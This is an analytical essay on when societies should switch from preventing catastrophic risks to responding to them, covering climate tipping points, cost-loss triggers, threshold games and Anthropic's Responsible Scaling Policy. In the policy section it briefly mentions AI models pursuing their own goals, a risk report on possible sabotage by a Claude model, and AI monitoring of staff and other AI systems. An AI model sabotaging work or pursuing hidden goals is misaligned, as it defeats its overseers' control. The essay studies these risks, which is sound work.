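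*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In such a catastrophe, no single moment marks the crossing of a tipping point. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event such as a superintelligent system taking control.

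Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, people who no longer trust official information are harder to organise during a blackout.

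The final shock before a collapse is easy to date, but it is not the point of no return, because the same shock might have caused only brief disruption in a healthier society. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of an ordinary shock causing collapse is 0.1% a year at first, 1% a year a decade later and 10% a year a decade after that. The risk grows a hundredfold, but collapse does not become unavoidable in any particular year. A policy of starting mitigation only after a decisive event would leave this whole increase in risk unaddressed.

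Liu, Lauta and Maas had already criticised research on existential risk for concentrating on single events. Their *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024) treats risk as the product of a hazard and a society's vulnerability and exposure to it. This approach suggests measuring vulnerability directly, for example by how long a city could function without its computer networks. It also makes the line between prevention and response less important, because the same measure can serve both purposes. For example, a power grid that engineers can run by hand makes society less vulnerable before an attack and limits the damage if one happens.

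Because Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, it shows how such a collapse could happen but not how likely it is. Societies also repair themselves, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Slow damage gives people more time to notice and correct it than a sudden takeover would, but each harm on its own may look too small to justify an expensive response. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds through risk assessment, past experience, expert judgement and regular monitoring, but leaves the values to future work.

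### The dispute over the term "tipping point"

Kopp and colleagues think talk of tipping points does more harm than good. They complain that researchers now use the term for changes as different as the loss of the Amazon forest, food waste and falling prices for clean energy, and they think it suggests a precision about thresholds that the science lacks. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that many participants in climate negotiations confused tipping points with the temperature targets governments had agreed on. If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens, people may conclude that scientists raised a false alarm and trust the next warning less.

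Kopp and colleagues also doubt that tipping points prompt people to act. Governments tend to change policy after a visible crisis, as when New York put a lot of money into climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012. A tipping point is hard to recognise even while a system is crossing it. Kopp told the news site Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

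Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on motivation. They cite a survey in which the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts about whether society could respond effectively. In an experiment, people who read about tipping points did not differ significantly from those who read about gradual climate change in how much control they thought people had over climate change. That result gives little support to either the hope that tipping points inspire action or the fear that they cause despair.

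Tim Lenton, one of the scientists who brought the term into climate research, told Grist that tipping points are real and well established, and that the critique might lead readers to think they do not exist. He also said that, in his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. This is one advocate's impression and no stronger evidence than the survey.

Milkoreit and Willcock argue more convincingly that tipping changes what governments need to plan for. Northern Europe could keep getting warmer and wetter, or it could become much colder and drier within decades if the Atlantic circulation collapsed. A plan for gradual warming would be of little use in the second case. They add that when a change would be severe and irreversible, not knowing the threshold is a reason to act earlier. Kopp and colleagues agree that people should prepare for such outcomes, but would call them "potential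 surprises" and plan for them without assuming that a threshold exists.

Kopp and colleagues would also like scientists to say separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. This would help anyone deciding when to commit to a response, because irreversibility determines whether prevention can still succeed later, and speed determines how long people have to prepare. The loss of an ice sheet, for example, is irreversible but slow.

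Kopp and colleagues' most practical demand is that anyone who wants to govern by tipping points should specify what they would do "if, and only if" they knew that a system was about to cross one. Some coastal planners already allow for the collapse of ice sheets without needing to know the date. For most other climate tipping points, Kopp and colleagues find that nobody has identified any special preparations, which leaves only faster emission cuts and attempts to cool the planet or preserve the ice artificially. They are right to ask for specific actions, but their condition is too strict. In the 29% example, nobody would know that the pressure was about to cross the threshold, so a plan that depended on this knowledge would never start. The plan would have to state a probability instead.

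## How much evidence should trigger the switch to response

How likely the danger must be to justify starting a response depends on what the response costs and how much good it would do. Global Tipping Points' *Building on existing science policy engagement processes* (2023) describes an early warning signal as a sign that prevention is failing and that people need to step up their response quickly in case further emission cuts are not enough. But a weak signal might justify a cheap response and not an expensive one.

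### Comparing the cost with the loss

The simplest rule is to act when the expected benefit of acting is greater than the cost:

p × L × a > C

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, a is the share of that loss the response would avert, and C is the cost of the response. Dividing both sides by L × a gives the trigger:

p = C / (L × a)

Suppose a response costs 2, the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and the response would avert half of that loss (figures in this and later examples are invented unless a source is named). The trigger is then a 2/50, or 4%, probability of catastrophe. People who always acted at exactly 4% would face about 24 false alarms for every real catastrophe. They would break even, because their 25 responses would cost 50 and the one that mattered would save 50.

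The trigger also determines how strong a warning sign has to be. If the catastrophe had a 1% chance beforehand, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises that chance to 14%, well above the trigger. A sign with a ratio of 4 raises it to 3.9%, just below the trigger.

People who face different costs of acting should use different thresholds for the same evidence. An agency that could get the same benefit at a cost of 0.5 should start at 1%. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore expect that governments and other users will need a "dashboard" of warnings set for different purposes. They also point out that nobody needs a warning before taking an action that costs nothing and can only help.

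The cost of responding includes whatever people give up to do it. If they take staff away from prevention work that was worth 1.5, the total cost is 3.5 and the trigger rises to 7%.

Ending prevention is a separate decision with its own trigger. If prevention costs 2 and would save the whole 100 if it can still work, it is worth keeping until the chance that it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen falls below 2%. While that chance is above 2%, and the chance of a catastrophe despite prevention is above 4%, people should pay for both prevention and response.

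The rule works only if someone can estimate the numbers. Du Plessis and colleagues say that decision-makers need to know which futures are possible, which actions are available, and how much would be lost by acting or not acting. They think people are much more likely to know these things about the near future.

The rule also treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning systems*, find that the best design for a warning system depends on both people's attitudes to risk and the size of the damage. A government that particularly wants to avoid the worst outcomes should set its trigger below 4%.

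### When it pays to wait

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait for better evidence. Waiting avoids an unnecessary response if the alarm turns out to be false, but a late response may do less good.

Suppose the probability is 5%, and responding now would cost 2 and avert 80% of a loss of 100. A test will be ready later. It gives a positive result in 90% of true cases and in 10% of false ones, and people who wait will respond only if it is positive. They will then respond in 14% of cases, at an average cost of 0.28. The test will miss a real catastrophe in 0.5% of cases, which adds 0.5 to the expected loss. The rest depends on how much a late response can still avert:

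| Choice | Expected cost of responding | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Respond now | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Wait, if a late response averts 20% | 0.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Wait, if a late response averts 80% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Waiting is the better choice if a late response would avert more than about 51% of the loss.

Without the option to wait for the test, people should respond once the probability passes 2/80, or 2.5%. With that option, the trigger for responding immediately rises to 2.8% if a late response averts 20% of the loss, and to about 19% if it still averts 80%. A probability of 5% would therefore justify an immediate response only in the first case. People should find out how quickly their response would lose its effect before arguing about the probability.

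Real indicators can be much worse than this test. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* reports a study by Burthe and colleagues, who checked long-term records of 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organisms. With rising variance as the indicator, 9% of the results were correct warnings, 53% were false alarms and 38% were misses, so the indicator detected only about one in five real changes.

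If the test in the example caught only 20% of true cases, even a negative result would leave a 4.5% chance of catastrophe. That is above the 2.5% trigger, so people should respond without waiting for the result.

Evidence may also arrive continuously. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a planner who can make one expensive, permanent cut in emissions. The planner does not know whether the harm done by each unit of pollution tends to rise or fall over time, so they watch the harm and keep updating the probability that it tends to rise. The best policy is to make the cut as soon as that probability passes a certain level.

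The level of evidence that triggers the switch rises over time, because the planner wants to be more certain before acting as more information comes in. Larger random swings in the harm make the planner act later on average, while a steeper trend in either direction makes the planner act earlier.

In this model, damage builds up gradually and no tipping point makes the cut useless. If there were a point of no return ahead, a rising trigger would be dangerous, because people would demand more certainty just as their response was becoming less effective.

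### Triggers for an unknown threshold

Sometimes people learn where a threshold is only by moving towards it. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager who takes from a reserve of a valuable resource, which also rises and falls at random. If the reserve ever drops to an unknown level, the system tips and the manager has to carry on in worse conditions.

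The manager learns about the tipping point only when the reserve reaches a new low. Suppose the tipping point was at first equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the reserve now stands at 75, and its lowest level so far is 60. Going back down to 60 is safe because the reserve has been there before without tipping, but going from 60 to 59 carries a 1 in 60 chance of tipping.

Under the cost-loss rule, if each unit is worth 2 to the manager and tipping would mean a loss of 100, a risk of up to 2% per unit is worth taking. Ignoring the random changes, the manager should stop at 50, where the next unit carries a risk of 1 in 50, or 2%.

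When the reserve changes randomly, a bad season can push it to a new low even if the manager takes nothing. Décamps and colleagues show that the best policy then depends on both the current level and the lowest level so far. In some cases the manager should let the reserve grow before taking anything, and in others the manager should take a large amount at once.

There are also cases with no best policy. The manager would like to draw the reserve straight down to some lower level but stop at the tipping point, which is impossible without knowing where it is. The closest substitute is to draw the reserve down very quickly to find the tipping point as soon as possible. This makes sense only because the manager survives the tipping and still has something left to manage, so it would be a very bad way to learn about an existential risk.

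Tipping has immediate effects in that model. Liski and Salanié add a delay, and one of their examples leads back to a version of the cost-loss rule. A planner gains u from each unit of carbon emissions. If total emissions have already crossed the threshold, each unit adds v to the damage when the catastrophe arrives. Suppose the total is already so high that going further would not be worth the risk. The planner should start bringing it back down when:

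m > u / (d × v)

As before, m is the chance of having already crossed the threshold. The factor d reduces the weight of the damage because it lies in the future:

d = λ / (λ + ρ)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which a catastrophe arrives once something has set it off, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. If the average delay is 20 years, λ is 5%, and with a discount rate of 2%, d is 0.71. If u is 2 and v is 50, the trigger is 5.6%, compared with 4% if there were no delay.

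This action counts as a response because it limits the damage from a catastrophe that may already be on its way. As in the epidemic example, the planner can ease the reduction as m falls, and total emissions can eventually return to their previous peak but not exceed it. The higher m was at the start, the longer the reduction lasts.

If u is greater than d × v, even certainty is not enough to justify a reduction, which is the fatalism described earlier. With u at 40, for example, the trigger would be 112%. Once m is high enough, the best policy in the model is to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain. But Liski and Salanié assume that restraint cannot delay a catastrophe once it is under way. If it could, the case for giving up would be weaker.

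Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about m might explain why Sweden had looser restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain. Liski and Salanié's explanation is an interpretation after the event, and they do not measure what the three governments believed.

### Whether warning systems make people safer

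People may take more risks because they have a warning system. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), model a system with an indicator that rises as the tipping point gets closer and a trigger value at which the system sends a warning. According to the University of Augsburg's summary of the study, *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, people with such a system start more cautiously. If no warning comes, they conclude that the tipping point is probably not close and take bigger risks. The total chance of tipping can be higher than it would be without a warning system.

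In a simple example, people can take up to ten steps, each worth 12 to them. One of the ten, with each equally likely, will cause tipping and a loss of 100. Without a warning system, the first step has a 10% chance of tipping. If no earlier step has caused tipping, the chance is 11% for the second and 12.5% for the third. The third step's expected loss of 12.5 exceeds its benefit of 12, so people stop after two.

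Now suppose a warning system catches 70% of fatal steps just beforehand and never raises a false alarm. Whenever it stays silent, the next step is safer than it would otherwise have been, and each of the first seven steps becomes worth taking:

| Policy | Steps taken if no warning comes | Total chance of tipping |
|---|---|---|
| No warning system | 2 | 20% |
| Warning system, with the old limit | 2 | 6% |
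| Warning system, going on while each step is worthwhile | 7 | 21% |

The people who take up to seven steps are acting reasonably, because their expected gain, after subtracting the expected loss from tipping, rises from about 3 to about 32. They use the system to get richer at roughly the same risk, although they could have used it to greatly reduce that risk.

Research from the University of Augsburg describes the same trade-off in choosing the trigger. One value gives the greatest economic benefit, another gives the greatest reduction in risk, and the sensible choices lie between them. For an existential risk, the trigger should be close to the safest value. People should also decide in advance how far they will go if no warning comes, or they may lose the whole safety benefit by taking more steps.

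Diekert and colleagues' model assumes that people's own actions lead directly to tipping, and that everyone understands how. Du Plessis and colleagues also conclude from the study that even a very accurate signal is useless unless somebody can act on it, and they cite evidence that people are likely to cooperate less to avoid a threshold when they are less certain where it is.

### When the loss is enormous

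The cost-loss rule sets a very low trigger when the potential loss is very large. If a response costs 2 and averts half the loss, raising the loss from 100 to 100 million lowers the trigger from a 4% probability to one in 25 million. If the loss is infinite, the trigger is zero, so any nonzero probability justifies a response.

The trigger probability is tiny even for a large but finite loss. Suppose people value avoiding extinction at 1,000 years of world output, and a response costing 1% of one year's output would avert half the loss. The trigger probability is then one in 50,000. The chance of a mistake in the theory behind the estimate may well be larger.

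Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that, for anyone who takes existential risks seriously, each risk acts like a black hole, pulling in resources from everything else people care about. There is always more to find out about such a risk, and the possible harm is so great that finding out more always seems worth the money.

In most decisions, at some point it becomes more important to decide than to be more certain. Courts and drug regulators therefore have fixed rules for how much evidence is enough, even though nobody can prove that they require exactly the right amount. Munthe thinks such rules are hard to defend when the possible harm is the end of humanity, because no delay or expense seems important by comparison.

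Munthe compares the reasoning for unlimited spending on existential risks to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should practise religion because even a small chance of eternal torment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. On this comparison, anyone who accepts such spending should explain why they don't also practise religion. Munthe then discusses three replies from Olle Häggström, author of a book on technology and the future of humanity.

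One reply is that many religions make incompatible demands, so Pascal's wager does not favour any of them. Munthe answers that humanity could also end in countless imaginable ways, so the same objection would leave people with no reason to act against any particular one. The comparison is not quite fair, because worshipping one god might anger another, whereas a store of food could help after a volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. But this does not settle how much food to store.

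Häggström also replies that the evidence for religious threats is much poorer than the evidence for existential risks. Munthe objects that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary, and that ignoring a danger because it is uncertain contradicts the reason for worrying about existential risks. Setting the standard would also mean deciding how much research a risk deserves, which was the original question. Häggström has a good case for asteroids, which astronomers can count, but a weaker one for risks that nobody has observed.

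The remaining reply is that people concerned about existential risk ask only for moderate efforts. Munthe doubts this is true of all of them, since Bostrom has called for making existential risk a global priority. Even if it is, they must still explain how such an enormous loss can justify only moderate spending.

Diminishing returns offer a partial explanation. The cost-loss rule applies to each extra unit of spending, so it counts only the share of the loss that this unit would avert. Once astronomers have found and tracked every large asteroid, another telescope looking for them averts nothing, however bad an impact would be. Spending on a well-understood risk can therefore reach a natural limit, but spending on a poorly understood one may not, because further research could always find something new. Even if spending on each risk is limited, the total for all existential risks could still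 crowd out ordinary spending.

### Munthe's two ways to set a limit

Munthe first proposes looking for an option that is "good enough". Suppose people can use a new technology at once, never use it, or study it for one to eight years before deciding. If five years of study would be good enough, stopping earlier is irresponsible, and continuing for longer is much harder to justify. By the same reasoning, doctors can accept more uncertainty about a new treatment for a serious disease when no other treatment exists. If a decent treatment is already available, they can wait for better evidence.

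It is hard to decide what counts as good enough. One approach is to choose a compromise among the options in each situation. Munthe points out that this goes wrong when every option is excellent or every option is terrible. It also fails for existential risks, because the huge potential loss moves the compromise towards spending everything. Munthe prefers a fixed standard for every situation, but nobody has worked out what it should be.

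The second proposal is more practical. People are reluctant to start a huge project with no clear plan or end, and reluctant to stop one they have started. If responding to existential risk seems to demand unlimited effort, they may do nothing at all. Munthe therefore recommends setting end-points and exit-points in advance. These can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as they work reasonably well.

Munthe considers this slightly more promising, and it fits the asteroid trackers' 1% threshold, which was somewhat arbitrary but worked. The famine trigger described earlier sets when rationing starts but not when it ends. A rule that rationing stops after two normal harvests could give it an exit-point.

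The practical proposal also has weaknesses. Munthe presents no evidence for the claims about human behaviour, trusting readers to recognise them from experience. Even if the claims are true, they show only that some limit is useful, not where to put it. An exit-point in the wrong place could end a response just before people needed it.

### Graded responses

Society can commit to some mitigation without committing everything it has. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) sets out six levels of action, from doing nothing at Level I to an extreme war footing at Level VI, where society organises its economies around reducing the risk of extinction.

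Tonn and Stiefel describe the risk with a lower and an upper probability, which is more honest than giving a single figure when experts disagree. The table shows how such a range could be used with the cost-loss rule. Its three steps are not Tonn and Stiefel's levels, and each step adds to the ones before it. The total loss is again 100.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of the loss averted | Trigger |
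|---|---|---|---|
| Write plans and train staff | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Build up food reserves | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| Go onto a war footing | 18 | 30% | 60% |

Suppose experts put the probability between 1% and 10%. The plans and training are justified anywhere in that range, while a war footing would require a probability far above 10%. The experts' disagreement matters only for the food reserves, which are justified at 10% but not at 1%. If new evidence moved the range to between 6% and 30%, the reserves would be justified across the whole range as well. A graded response lets people start the cheap steps without first agreeing on the expensive ones.

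The table has to use the extra cost and benefit of each step. Together, the three steps cost 20.1 and avert 90% of the loss, which would give a single trigger of about 22%. At 30%, a government using that trigger would take the last step, going onto a war footing, even though that step was not worth its extra cost.

When a probability range includes values above and below a trigger, evidence alone cannot settle what to do. Tonn and Stiefel connect the levels of action to three views about obligations to future generations, which they call no regrets, fairness and maintain options. People who agree about the probabilities could therefore choose different levels of action because they disagree about what they owe future generations.

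Obligations to future generations can lead to very strict standards. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, uses three such obligations to estimate the acceptable risk of extinction, and every estimate is at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

This limit cannot work as a trigger, though it may express how much the future matters. Even if only one in a billion impacts by asteroids more than a kilometre across caused extinction, the impact rate given earlier would put the yearly risk thousands of times above 10⁻²⁰. The risk has therefore exceeded the limit for as long as people have existed, so no new observation could show that it was time to act.

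### Dividing the budget between three layers

A government that has decided how much to spend still has to divide the money between prevention, response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing how easily it could halve the chance of a risk getting through each layer. The probability of extinction is the product of these three chances (c × g × e), so halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction.

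Comparing cuts in percentage points can be misleading here. In the example with values of 10%, 20% and 5%, cutting c from 10% to 5% halves the probability of extinction, but cutting g from 20% to 15% reduces it by only a quarter.

The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so it makes sense to move on to another layer as costs rise. Suppose the halvings cost:

| Layer | First halving | Second halving |
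|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 3 | 9 |
| Response | 1 | 4 |
| Resilience | 2 | 6 |

With a budget of 1, the government should spend it all on response. With a budget of 10, it can afford to halve the risk four times, twice through response and once through each of the other two layers. This lowers the probability of extinction from 0.1% to about 0.006%. Spending the whole budget on one layer would halve the risk at most twice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend funding all three layers only when the total budget is fairly large.

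They make an exception when one layer is almost certain to fail. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and very hard to halve, so the money should go to deflecting the asteroid and helping survivors find food.

Their method leaves out how one layer affects another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow the spread of disease but also delay research into a treatment. The method also doesn't show how to divide money between risks.

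A warning sign changes the best division of the budget. If it shows that prevention has certainly failed, the government can spend the 3 units set aside for prevention elsewhere. But the next available halving, the second one for resilience, costs 6, so the government would have to raise its budget from 10 to 13 to afford four halvings again.

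## Keeping to a trigger once it is reached

People can agree on a budget and a trigger in good faith and still do nothing when the evidence arrives. Under the famine trigger, governments start rationing once sunlight has been 10% below average for 30 days. Suppose one satellite measures a drop of 10.2% and the other measures 9.7%. Rationing will be expensive and unpopular. A neighbouring country refuses to ration and is buying up grain, and two of the five judges advise ministers who face an election. Any one of these problems could stop governments from acting.

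Economists have used laboratory experiments to study the problem of uncooperative neighbours. The AI company Anthropic has had all four problems with its own triggers.

### Games with a shared threshold

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend, plus €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, which stood for easy and difficult ways of fighting climate change. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The students could announce targets and pledges first, but were free to break them.

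With a threshold of 150 chips, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Each student went home with €32.50 if everyone bought their share, and €16 if nobody bought any.

Cooperation pays, but a student may be tempted to leave the last few chips to others. Holding back one expensive chip saves €0.95, because the student keeps €1 and loses the chip's €0.05 payment. If the group would otherwise just reach a known threshold, holding back that chip also costs the student €15, so it makes no sense. But suppose the threshold could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, and the group is aiming for the top of the range. One missing chip then raises the chance of disaster by only 1/w, and a selfish student will hold it back if:

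15 / w < 0.95

This is true when w is more than about 15.8. Students should therefore cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide and stop cooperating when it is 20 wide, even though the group as a whole would still gain from reaching the top. They behaved much as the theory predicts:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
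| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Only one of the 30 groups with wider ranges had any chance, at 7%. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect.

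The dividing line depends on the stakes. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 chips to 158, and even the widest range in the experiment should no longer prevent cooperation. That is mildly encouraging for existential risks, where the loss would be far greater. But people's response also depends on how likely they think the loss is. Managers who think there is only a 5% chance that a danger is real will treat a loss of €150 as €7.50, which moves the line back down to about 8 chips.

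In that game the students decided only once, and nobody learned anything new about the threshold before deciding. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, let groups of six contribute over ten rounds and gave some of them a surprise warning halfway through. Each player started with $40, and lost 90% of whatever they had left if the group fell short. The table shows how many groups contributed at least $120, which was either the known threshold or the middle of the range:

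| What the players knew about the threshold | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 9 of 10 |
| Between $0 and $240 | 3 of 10 |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $84 and $156 | 4 of 10 |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $108 and $132 | 7 of 10 |

The vaguer warning made little difference. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the rise from three successes to seven could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning reached $132, the total that guaranteed safety, although doing so would have cost just $22 per player.

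The same researchers then raised the contribution needed for safety. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played an online game in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. When the threshold was known to be 100 tokens, half of what the group owned, every group reached it. When it was known to be 150, only 64% did. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28% of groups reached 150. Knowing the threshold may therefore not be enough if avoiding the danger takes a large share of what people have.

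Other groups in that experiment began knowing only that the threshold was between 50 and 150, and learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They contributed much more from then on, but only 28% of those given a rough range and 36% of those given a precise one reached 150. The rules limited a group to 100 tokens over the last five rounds, so any group that had contributed fewer than 50 before those rounds could no longer reach 150.

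Students and online volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how governments would behave in a real emergency, but the games do isolate one cause of failure. The players understood the threshold and the penalty, and many groups still failed because each member could gain by leaving the cost to others.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments like those the Carnegie Endowment describes. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, planning to define them once it knew more.

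Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that persuaded governments to act. The highest levels would probably need safeguards that no company could provide alone, and Anthropic expected governments to be helping by then.

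Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that the original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

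Anthropic admitted to some small lapses at the same time, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush them (Anthropic, 2026).

The trigger for chemical and biological weapons worked reasonably well. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, but it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic could afford the safeguards and did not need its rivals to adopt them too. That same month, however, in what it called a minor revision, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

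By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing a test is very different from making a weapon, so it could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and it complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

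A trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), illustrates the delay. They tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the trial had not covered.

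Slow trials are more useful for raising an alarm than for cancelling one. If the mid-2025 models had helped novices a great deal, their successors would presumably have helped at least as much, so the finding would still have been useful in February. A finding of no significant help is much weaker evidence about stronger models.

Automated research raised a similar difficulty. One of Anthropic's thresholds was for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it issued version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the threshold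 and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, although the old threshold did not require one.

### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic mainly argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that governments had been slow to act and that ambiguous evidence made it hard to persuade anyone else. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet provide the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers. Williams and Freund report, as a further reason, that a trigger with such expensive consequences gave Anthropic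 an incentive not to admit reaching it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish nonbinding safety goals, and report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a much more credible warning than a written report. They also think other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep. They welcome the risk reports, especially because they can cover models the company uses only internally, though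 they note that Anthropic will still mostly be "grading its own homework".

Some critics complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. Others think it was binding and that the company now plays this down. The timing supports the critics. Anthropic rewrote its triggers when it could no longer easily show that its models were below them, which is what writing them in advance should prevent. It gave up the commitment because of a forecast that one company would pause while less careful ones carried on, and it acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen".

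The forecast may well be right. If it is, Anthropic made its mistake in 2023, when it promised something it would be willing to do only if others did it too. The ASL-3 trigger survived because Anthropic could bear the burden of following it alone.

### A threshold met in November 2026

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Under this version, the threshold for automated research is reached if models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improved models ninefold in a year, they would now have to improve them about 81-fold (9 × 9).

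In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from figures in the full version of the report that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

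METR's separate assessment of Anthropic in October left it unclear whether the company had reached the trigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3, which puts the trigger value of 2 well inside the range. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

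On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decision too late. Anthropic had admitted in the previous version of the prospectus that it once noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. Counting expectations means the trigger can be reached earlier, but it is also harder to check, because Anthropic has not published all of its forecasts.

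Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research and complete records of its AI development. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. But the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

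Anthropic therefore took a costly step after its policy had stopped requiring one. That counts against the view that a company will do only what it has committed to do. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and holding back a release does not necessarily slow its internal research, where the acceleration happens.

### Whether a warning shot would force action

Anthropic hoped its thresholds would create agreement about the danger before anyone was harmed, but found that they mostly did not. Some people hope instead that a warning shot would make governments act.

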